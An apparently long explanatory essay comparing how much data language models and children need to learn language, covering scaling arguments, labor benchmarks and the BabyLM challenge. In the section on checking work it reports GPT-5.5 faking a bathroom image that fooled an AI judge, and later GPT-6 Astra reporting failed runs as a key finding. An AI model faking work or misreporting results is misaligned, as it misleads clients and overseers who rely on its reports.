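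The abilities of blind people are a more serious problem for this reply. In a comment on Knoche's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that vision, as he recalled, supplies more than 99% of the data going to the brain. Yet people born blind, he said, are about as capable as anyone else except where sight matters, and so are deafblind people. If the volume of sensory data made human learning efficient, lacking nearly all of it should severely impair learning. Patel makes the same argument.

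The strength of this argument depends partly on the 99% figure. Knoche thinks that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together add as much data as vision does, in which case a blind child loses about half the data. Deafblind people would still be hard to explain. Gwern adds the qualification that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence but do much worse on language tasks, which matters because the data gap is about language.

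A more modest version of the reply is compatible with the evidence from blind people. A blind child still handles a cup, drinks from it and drops it, and a little experience of this kind may be enough to make sense of a great many sentences. Knoche's example is a child who hears "zebra" while looking at one. The child already divides the world into animals and objects, so they only have to attach the new word to what they see. A model that learns from text alone has to work out what a zebra is from the words around it. This seems a plausible explanation for why the model needs more text, but it doesn't remove the gap.

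Linzen doubted that non-verbal experience could make up for the gap between 50 million words for a person and 130 billion for T5, a factor of 2,600. LeCun's arithmetic shows that people have enough of this experience to offset the gap in quantity. It can't show that seeing more makes up for hearing fewer words, which is why Linzen wanted people to train models on images and text together.

Carey also objected that anyone who adds vision to the child's data should add walking, recognizing faces and catching a ball to the child's achievements, and GPT-3 can do none of these. Kokotajlo replied that nobody had trained a network the size of a brain on the mixture of data that a person gets, so nobody could say it would do worse. He was right that the experiment hadn't been done, but without it nobody could say that the network would do as well as a person, either.

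### Evolution as earlier training

Some people argue that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining over hundreds of millions of years, and that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens had to make up for that too.

Patel answers that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, which is an overestimate. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can be recorded in 2 bits because it is one of four letters. That makes 750 megabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them, and evolution can't have passed on a finished, trained network.

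Evolution could have passed on a good way of training a network. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces, and the genome's 750 megabytes leave plenty of room for a brain's layout, its learning rules and its built-in rewards. Patel thinks evolution found something like the right settings and loss functions. Frank lists two older ideas from developmental psychology: infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brain structures that lead them to acquire it quickly. Knoche adds drives like hunger and curiosity, and notes that game-playing programs with a built-in reward for novelty beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set, including ones where ordinary rewards are too rare to learn from.

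In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, and takes a key to a door. People given no instructions finished it in 1.8 minutes on average. The researchers then changed how the game looked but not its structure, and tested each version on 120 new players.

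| What the players saw | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks that hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
| Textures that hid which surfaces were usable | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes |
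| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the game.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that learned by trial and error, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, which had no prior expectations about them. But it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, a design that processes every part of an image in the same way. The design builds in a useful expectation without storing any trained weights, and a genome might do the same.

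The experiment also roughly indicates how much of the gap prior knowledge can explain. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, a gap of more than 1,300 to 1. With new textures that disguised the objects, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, a gap of roughly 600 to 1. Hiding every cue in the larger game slowed people down elevenfold. These slowdowns, of about twofold and elevenfold, are much smaller than a thousandfold gap, but the experiment didn't remove all prior knowledge. Even players in the hardest version still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

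All the players were adults, so the experiment can't show which expectations they were born with. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but can't reliably tell a step from a cliff until about eighteen months. The expectations that mattered most in the game appear earliest. Some of them may be innate, while children have plenty of time to learn the later ones.

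Knoche makes a similar argument about driving. Teenagers learn it in a few dozen hours, but he describes this as fine-tuning after almost two decades of pretraining. Byrnes accepts that comparing thirty hours of lessons with a self-driving company's data is unfair, but he argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could train for eighteen years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours, because if one could, somebody would have built self-driving cars that way. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but even this optimistic guess is still far more than thirty hours.

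The evolutionary reply is a good explanation of why children need less data, but it doesn't refute the claim that they do. If evolution found a better learning procedure, as Patel suspects, then Linzen is right about inductive bias, and we also know where the bias came from. Patel adds that a slow start can't explain why models still need so many examples per skill after pretraining has made up for that start.

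### Predicting text is a different job

GPT-3 learned to predict the next token, while children learn to talk to people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on GPT-3's task. Sixty participants read web text and guessed each token before seeing it, making 18,530 guesses in all. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same text. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took around five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

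A commonly cited earlier figure put people well ahead of GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced it to researchers who had only asked people to rate how human some sentences seemed, and had then extrapolated far beyond their data. In a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people how likely one token was compared with another, and estimated that people also assign probabilities less accurately than a small version of GPT-2.

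These results somewhat exaggerate the models' advantage. People don't naturally think in tokens, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Many people are also bad at giving probabilities. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may do better because they store more general knowledge than a person can, which helps with the many names and product descriptions in web text.

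If the ability in question is predicting web text, no person has matched GPT-3 with any amount of data, so the ratio of 2,250 doesn't compare the amounts of data needed to learn the same ability. GPT-3 used some unknown share of its 300 billion training tokens to learn things that no child learns.

However, this doesn't show that GPT-3 is efficient. To show that, we would need to know how little text a model needs to match people at something people are good at. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherently than GPT-2 even though they are worse at predicting text, because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Frank noted that researchers tend to give models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help, so part of the apparent difference may come from the tests. But he expected a gap to remain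 after fairer testing, since adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for language models after encountering only a tiny fraction as much language.

### Exploring and talking

Frank's remaining explanation is that children get a different kind of language. Much of it comes from conversations they take part in, and adults often simplify what they say to them. GPT-3 was trained on existing text, and it could not ask the writers what they meant or influence what came next.

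Caroline Rowland and colleagues built a broader theory on this idea in *Constructing language* (2025). As the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) describes it, children learn quickly because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. They combine sight, sound, touch and smell, which give them coordinated clues to what people are talking about. They also create their own opportunities to learn, by crawling toward a new toy or pointing at something so that an adult will talk about it. They can learn from more things as their social and motor skills grow.

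The institute says a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Dividing GPT-3's 300 billion tokens by 92,000 gives about 3.3 million a year, very close to Hart and Risley's lowest rate of 3.2 million words, so the figure may well treat tokens as words spoken in a household where people talk little. Rowland and colleagues take the gap as their starting point, and their framework explains how people and models learn differently.

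In theory, active learning could explain the whole gap in data efficiency, because a learner that always picks the most informative example can need exponentially fewer examples than one that takes whatever comes. Gwern accepts the theory but doubts that children learn this way. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and they seem to explore a new game mostly at random, so an adult would learn it much faster. He also thinks that if having a body mattered much, training on robot data should have made models better at other tasks, and so far it hasn't. Instead, robots have benefited from models trained on text.

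Gwern's point about the videos is weaker than it sounds. A two-year-old may get something new from the fortieth viewing, and an adult who finds the child's choices wasteful already knows what the child is trying to learn. The evidence about conversation is a stronger objection to the theory. Tseltal infants understand many words although adults rarely speak to them, so hearing a lot of speech directed at them can't be essential, at least for early vocabulary. But the infants can watch what the people they overhear are doing.

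Frank saw some support for the social explanation in newer language models, which developers train further on people's judgments of their answers. He thought this "interaction training" was probably why ChatGPT responds so well in conversation. However, developers add it after pretraining, and the pretraining corpora have kept growing. The training has made the models better at conversation, but there is not yet evidence from it that they could have learned the language from less text.

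## The view that models can reach general capability without learning efficiently

Some people accept that GPT-3 learned far less efficiently than a child, but deny that this limits what such models can eventually do. They think the data gap shows how language models acquire abilities, but little about which abilities they can eventually acquire. They can answer yes to Pinker's engineering question and no to his scientific one, because GPT-3 may be a poor model of a child's mind even if its successors can do most of what a mind does.

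### Gwern's case for scale

The best-known early statement of this view is Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and had much the same design, yet it was far better at learning tasks from its prompt. Gwern took this as evidence that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at very large scale. If so, developers can get more of it by building larger networks and giving them more data and computing power. He attributed a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, that scale matters but researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

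To explain why guessing the next word would lead to anything like intelligence, Gwern described what a model learns as its loss falls. He measured the loss in bits per character, and his figures are rough estimates from watching small models train.

| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and where spaces fall | 5 |
| Words, spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
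| Which words tend to appear together | Just under 3 |
| Sentences that make sense | 2 |
| A few sentences in a row that sound human | 1 to 2 |

The last stages of learning help explain why models need so much data. One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". If a model picks "he" or "she" at random, its loss over the whole sentence is only about one bit higher than that of a model that always gets the pronoun right, a difference of less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it barely changes the loss. Mistakes about whether a character is still alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, change it even less. So a text predictor learns surface patterns first, and needs an enormous amount of text to learn from the rare cases that require reasoning.

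Gwern also thought that large amounts of data push a model from shortcuts to general rules. A network trained on a few thousand sums can memorize the answers. With enough sums, the memorized table takes up more room than the rule for addition, and training starts to favor the rule. This fits Linzen's observation that BERT used word order more like people do after researchers gave it extra examples.

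According to Gwern, a model trained on enough different tasks learns what tasks tend to be like, which makes it "dramatically more sample-efficient" on the next one. He cited experiments with video games that generate their own levels. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately, but programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. On this account, inefficient pretraining gives a model the inductive bias that makes its in-context learning efficient. Nostalgebraist's flat curves are a reason to doubt that GPT-3's in-context learning had become very efficient.

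Gwern listed several ways the hypothesis could fail. For example, training "might require more text than exists", or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He also estimated that people predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and argued that a model which matched them would have to understand what they understand. This part of the essay has not held up well, because Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict web text worse than GPT-3 does, and GPT-3 plainly didn't understand everything that people do. Gwern also admitted that nobody could say in advance which abilities a given drop in loss would bring, so his hypothesis is hard to test in detail.

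### Spreading the cost

A person who needed 225 billion words to learn English would never finish. Patel imagines someone who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent developer. This person would reach retirement age with most of the code still unread, and even someone who finished could work on only one project at a time. A model's developers can avoid both problems by spreading the training over thousands of chips and copying the trained weights as often as they like.

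The copies are cheap to run. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, at list prices for computing, while generating 100 pages of text took a few cents' worth of electricity. If training costs $C$, people use the model $N$ times, and each use costs $r$ to run, then

$$\text{cost per use} = \frac{C}{N} + r.$$

An example with invented numbers shows how much inefficiency this can offset. Suppose a person spends $50,000 learning a skill and uses it 50,000 times in a career. A model that learns the same skill 10,000 times less efficiently costs $500 million to teach. The table leaves out wages and running costs.

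| Learner (invented figures) | Cost of learning | Number of uses | Learning cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $50,000 | 50,000 | $1 |
| Model, common task | $500 million | 5 billion | $0.10 |
| Model, rare task | $500 million | 50,000 | $10,000 |

The model breaks even at 500 million uses. More generally, a learner that costs 10,000 times as much to teach breaks even when people use it 10,000 times as often. That much use is quite possible for drafting emails or fixing common bugs, but not for a procedure that only one company follows.

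Training a first model inefficiently can also reduce the training the next one needs. After OpenAI trained a program to play the video game Dota 2, it trained a second version from scratch. The second needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the first, because the engineers had already worked out the code and the design. Gwern wrote that making something efficient is easier once it exists.

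### Data that nobody wrote

A model that learns inefficiently needs a lot of data, and language models could run out of text to train on. Developers have responded mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks them, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In programming, the checker can be a set of tests that the model's code has to pass. Patel describes this process as a way to manufacture data, in which developers use computing power to find good answers and then train the model to predict them, much as it learned to predict web pages.

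This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in every 100 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, and on average it produces five solutions to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance of any success in 500 is 0.05%, so there is almost never anything to train on. In Patel's account, this is why companies still need so many worked examples from human experts, which raise the model's chances enough for it to learn from its own attempts.

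In the 2021 discussion where Carey distinguished total from marginal sample efficiency, Vladimir Nesov argued that self-generated data makes the usual comparison with people misleading. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero was a very inefficient learner if the games it played count as data. (Carey said that AlphaGo, an earlier program, needed more than 100 times as many games as a person could play in a lifetime.) If only games supplied by people count, AlphaZero was infinitely efficient, because it used none.

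Nesov thought a language model could do something similar if somebody found a reliable way for it to improve on its own output. It would start from human writing and then train on a larger and better body of text that it had produced itself, with no change to the learning algorithm. Kokotajlo took this to mean that a chatbot could learn a fact from a single mention if the system around it turned that mention into a large set of practice material. If so, developers could make up for poor sample efficiency with more computing power. He guessed that this would take a few orders of magnitude more.

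Go is an ideal case, because the rules settle who has won. Computer-checked mathematics and much of programming are nearly as good. But no rule determines whether a legal brief is persuasive or a market report is useful, so companies still depend on human experts for such work. This suggests that Nesov's idea has so far worked for only some subjects.

### The record since GPT-3

Models have become far more capable since 2020, but there is little sign that they learn nearly as efficiently as people. By Patel's estimate, the leading models train on at least 50,000 times as many tokens as a person encounters by adulthood. He thinks most of the progress has come from more and better data. As evidence, he notes that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data, but not training tricks, by collecting a model's answers, he argues. This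 is suggestive, but training tricks can also spread when rivals read the same research and hire each other's staff.

The Remote Labor Index is a good test of whether this progress carries over to paid work. It consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

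| Results published | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the November scores, and Hinchcliffe (2026) presents them in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Some of the early rise is due to better equipment. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize its work. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had this help, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high. Hinchcliffe points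 out that 41.3% is a share of selected projects, not of the world's jobs.

The change in mathematics is just as large. In 2020, Gwern explained that GPT-3 got five-digit sums right much more often if the prompt put commas in the numbers. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. About 1,000 agents did the work together, all using a model that Anthropic had to train only once. Mathematicians had known the proof since the 1990s, but the model also solved two open problems in black hole physics.

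This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that inefficient learners would stall well below professional work. It doesn't show that they can do all of that work, since even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on 58.7% of the projects. It also doesn't confirm Gwern's strongest version of the hypothesis, that scale alone is enough, because developers added reinforcement learning and a great deal of expert data. Those additions work better for some skills than for others.

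### Where data are scarce

The most serious objection is that this route needs either plenty of examples or a reliable way to check results, and some important skills have neither. Patel's main example is robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while developers have collected millions of hours of remote-control demonstrations without producing robots that can do complex, open-ended work. If people do better here because they learn more efficiently, more text won't help.

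Newer evidence weakens the example somewhat. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the model can control physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and beat most systems built specifically for robots. Apparently a model can apply some of what it learns from subjects with a lot of data to a subject with little. Still, unscrewing a bottle cap is much simpler than an ordinary day's work in a kitchen or on a building site.

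Patel's other example, driving, supports the view he is questioning. He estimates that self-driving cars needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of experience with the physical world. But Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver. Driving is a single skill with a huge number of users, so the data was worth paying for.

Learning on the job is harder to achieve through large-scale training, because every workplace has its own software, clients and unwritten rules, and few generate enough data to train on. Long projects are also harder to train on. If a checker reports only success or failure, each attempt gives the training procedure about one bit of information, and an attempt at a month-long project takes a month of work. Developers can run many attempts in parallel, but they have to pay for all of them.

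In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. They did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks. Given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one. That counts against Carey's claim that trained models pick up new tasks as easily as people do. But Epoch had already dropped making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees.

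Checking a model's work can also be difficult. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human judges with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. A developer who used such a judge for reinforcement learning would be training the model to fool it. Scores on the index have still risen quickly, so skills that lack an automatic check may be slow and expensive to teach but still achievable.

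### Which jobs, and whether AI can fix its own inefficiency

AI companies want to automate office work and AI research, and Patel asks whether either goal requires models to learn as efficiently as people. He thinks much office work doesn't. Many accountants and analysts do the same tasks, so a company can collect examples of those tasks, train a model on them, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. He takes AI companies' growing revenue as a sign that this approach is already worth a great deal.

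He expects the jobs that last to be those that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He includes software engineering, and says he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, because AI makes their work more valuable. Software engineering is a demanding test of his argument because automatic checks work best on software. If models can take over engineers' unusual problems as well as their routine ones, it is hard to see which office jobs would be safer.

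For the remaining jobs, Patel says the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. The plan works only if an inefficient learner can do original research. Patel leaves that question for a later essay, but he criticizes both those who dismiss the possibility and those who assume that a godlike AI follows automatically.

Sample efficiency is a better target for such researchers than most open problems because they can measure it. They can train a small model on a fixed amount of text, change the method, and see whether the loss falls. However, each attempt requires a training run, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The researchers also have to recognize when an experiment is broken. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer.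 It then reported these failures as a key finding about the abilities of the models it was studying.

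## What models learn from 100 million words or fewer: the BabyLM experiments

The number of words GPT-3 was trained on doesn't show how many it needed for any particular ability. Researchers can measure that by training models on about as many words as a child hears and then testing them. The number needed depends heavily on the ability. Models trained on 100 million words learn most of the English grammar in the standard tests, but they learn little about the world and can't reliably learn a task from their prompt.

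### Learning curves from 1 million to 30 billion words

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) studied how RoBERTa, one of the models in Linzen's table, changes as its training text grows. RoBERTa and BERT are masked language models, which learn to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-3 uses only the words that come before. The team tested the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and twelve RoBERTa-type models, three trained on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words.

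One of their tests was BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one of them is acceptable:

- Nobody ate more than two cookies.
- Nobody ate at least two cookies.

A model gets the pair right if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. Guessing would score 50%. The model needs no fine-tuning or instructions to take the test.

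The cookie sentences belong to a group that none of the models mastered, including RoBERTa itself. But nearly all the improvement on agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, happened between 1 million and 10 million words. The models needed up to 100 million words for questions and similar constructions, where a word stands far from the place it relates to. With 100 million words, they scored within 9 points of people on BLiMP overall, and 300 times as much text added only 6 more points. The team also trained small classifiers to recover grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. They estimated that 90% of the possible improvement there came with fewer than 20 million words.

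On most tasks in SuperGLUE, the set of language-understanding tests on Linzen's leaderboard, scores by contrast rose fastest after the first billion words and were still rising at 30 billion. Scores on a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to also improved mainly after the first billion. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the extra text mostly supplies common-sense knowledge, which people get largely from outside language. They also considered that a model may encode a grammatical feature long before it uses it.

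T5's developers, however, had found that a model trained on about 500 million words could do as well on such tasks as one trained on 34 billion, if the smaller text was repeated so that both trained for the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues had stopped training their smaller models early, so some of the apparent need for more text may be a need for more training on the same text.

In *BabyBERTa*, Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained a RoBERTa-type model on much less text, 5 million words of language acquisition data, to simulate the language a child encounters between the ages of one and six. Frank's lower bound for those five years is slightly higher, at 6 million words. The model's best version scored 80.3% on a grammar test named Zorro, according to the developers' Hugging Face page, *BabyBERTa 2*. RoBERTa scored 82.6% after training on about 6,000 times as much text.

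### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge turned this kind of experiment into a yearly contest, starting in 2023. Its organizers come from universities such as New York University and ETH Zürich, and from companies including IBM and Meta. They include Linzen and Zhang's collaborator Alex Warstadt. Entrants to the "Strict" track train a model on at most 100 million words, and entrants to "Strict-Small" on at most 10 million. The 100-million limit is based on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve, which the organizers rounded up. Ten million words corresponds to what a child hears in the first two to five years.

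They also supply a developmentally plausible corpus, meaning training text whose amount, and as far as possible its kind, matches what a child meets. They changed the mixture considerably after the first round:

| Source | Words in 2023 | Words in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 4 million | 29 million |
| Conversations between adults | 9 million | 9 million |
| Film subtitles | 31 million | 20 million |
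| Educational video subtitles | 10 million | None |
| Children's books and stories | 9 million | 26 million |
| Other books | 9 million | None |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | None |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15 million | 15 million |

Only about 56% of the first corpus was speech of any kind, and much of that came from film scripts. The organizers would have had trouble doing better, because they knew of fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children at the time.

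The tests have varied from year to year. These are the most important ones:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the acceptable sentence in a pair | 50% |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | After fine-tuning, answer questions about a text or judge whether one sentence follows from another | Varies by task |
| MSGS | After fine-tuning, apply a grammatical rule rather than a superficial one | About 0, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
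| EWoK | Prefer the text that fits common-sense knowledge of the world | 50% |
| Entity tracking | Choose the right contents of a box after objects have moved around | 20% |

MSGS comes closest to what Linzen wanted because it measures inductive bias directly. In one of its tasks, the fine-tuning examples label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. A model could learn that the label depends on whether the sentence contains an adjective, or on whether it contains the word "the". Test sentences like "A big dog barked" separate the two rules. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one. In earlier experiments, RoBERTa-type models needed more than a billion words of training text before they favored grammatical rules at all.

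### 2023: small models beside Llama 2

The first round drew 31 teams and 162 models. ELC-BERT, from Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won the Strict and Strict-Small tracks. It belongs to the LTG-BERT family, a version of BERT that combines several published improvements to the network's design. Contextualizer, from another team, won a third track, Loose, which also allowed data other than text. For comparison, the organizers ran the same tests on RoBERTa and on Llama 2, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives these scores:

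| Model | Words in training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | About 1.5 trillion | 84% | 84% | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | About 30 billion | 87% | 79% | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85% | 78% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Organizers' best baseline | 100 million | 75% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Organizers' best baseline | 10 million | 63% | 62% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

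The highest BLiMP score from any entrant was about 3 points below the human score. ELC-BERT scored slightly higher than Llama 2 on BLiMP after training on about one fifteen-thousandth as much text, which is remarkable even though Llama 2's developers weren't aiming at this test. Llama 2 scored higher than the small models on GLUE, even though they were fine-tuned and it was only prompted.

ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 overall only because of its MSGS result, which counts for a fifth of the total score. Trained on only 10 million words, ELC-BERT leaned toward grammatical rules about as strongly as Llama 2 did, which suggests that a model can acquire this bias without billions of words. But a closely related model trained on 100 million words scored just 0.28 on MSGS, so the measure may not be very stable.

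But ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, or some 45 billion words in all, a fifth of what GPT-3 processed. In the smaller track, it made more than 2,000 passes. This repetition may also explain why its GLUE score is so close to RoBERTa's, even though Zhang and colleagues had found that such tasks need billions of words. Like T5, it could make up for a small text with repetition. The tests were also slightly easier, because the organizers removed every item with a word that appeared less than twice in the 10-million-word corpus.

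### 2024 and 2025: more computing power, then a limit on it

Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, a hybrid that learns both to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does, and to predict the next token, as GPT-3 does. The organizers had added a track for models trained on text and images, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes its tests, such as answering questions about pictures. No entry in that track beat the organizers' baselines. So far, images haven't helped these small models, although LeCun's argument about the optic nerve suggests they should. The conditions weren't ideal, because entrants had to work with image features that another network had already extracted.

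The organizers also noticed that models trained with more computing power tended to score higher in 2024, largely because they could make more passes over the text. So in 2025 they limited training to the equivalent of ten passes: 100 million words in the smaller track and 1 billion in the others, counting repeats. They retrained GPT-BERT under the new rule as a baseline. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these averages over the language tasks:

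| Track | Best entry | Score | Best baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | GPT-BERT | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | GPT-BERT | 57.3 |
| Text and images | BitMar | 49.0 | Flamingo | 55.8 |
| Interaction | BLM | 54.4 | SimPO | 54.1 |

No entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winner. GPT-BERT scored 5.7 points higher when trained on ten times as much text. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but all of them scored lower than Llama and people on GLUE. With the number of passes through the training text fixed, more computing power was associated with higher scores only in the interaction track.

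That track was new, and it tested the idea that children learn efficiently because they talk with people, using a larger model in place of the adult. In BLM, the small model continued a story, and a Llama model graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model then trained on the grades by reinforcement learning. It became noticeably better at telling coherent stories after less than a million tokens of interaction, but its average score was still well below that of GPT-BERT, which learned from text alone. This is weak evidence against the theory about children, because a grade for creativity is a poor substitute for a parent who sees what the child is pointing at.

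The 2025 round also scored models on how closely they resemble people, for instance on whether the words a model predicts poorly are the ones that readers spend longer on. Models that did better on the language tasks didn't necessarily do better on these measures. AMLM-Hard-Decay, which won the smaller track on language tasks, scored only 8.4 on them, while MoEP, which scored 5 points lower on the language tasks, got 31.5.

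### 2026: beyond English

The fourth round has a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which draws on BabyBabelLM, the collection from Jumelet and colleagues. Linzen had asked for tests in several languages, and a method that works only for English would be weak evidence of how children learn. BabyBabelLM is meant to contain the equivalent of 100 million English words in each of its 45 languages, but its developers could find only 10 million or 1 million for many of them.

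Entrants may mix the three languages however they like, up to 100 million words in total. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4* that the count adjusts for how much text each language needs to convey the same content, which is about 5% more in Dutch than in English and 1% less in Chinese. They kept the ten-pass limit but folded the image and interaction tracks into the main ones, because few people had entered them and nobody had done well. They also cleaned up the English corpus, which is meant to resemble a child's environment, because an analysis had found more hateful and sexualized sentences in it than in BERT's training text.

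In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe a model that ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it and beat their baseline by 11 points. They had a large language model summarize the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They also used a bigger network that processed text one character at a time. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on May 6, about two months before the deadline for workshop papers, the best grammar score on the contest's leaderboard in any of the three languages was 80.75%, for English. It also reports 85.97% for a model trained only on French, though on a separate test of Quebec French.

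### Why putting easy sentences first mostly failed

Adults often speak to toddlers in short, simple sentences, so many entrants tried to give models the same advantage through curriculum learning, which orders the training text from easy to hard. It was the most popular approach in 2023, when 13 of the 31 teams tried it. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, and some gradually enlarged the model's vocabulary. Most found no consistent improvement. One team tested many variants with careful controls and won an award for its negative result.

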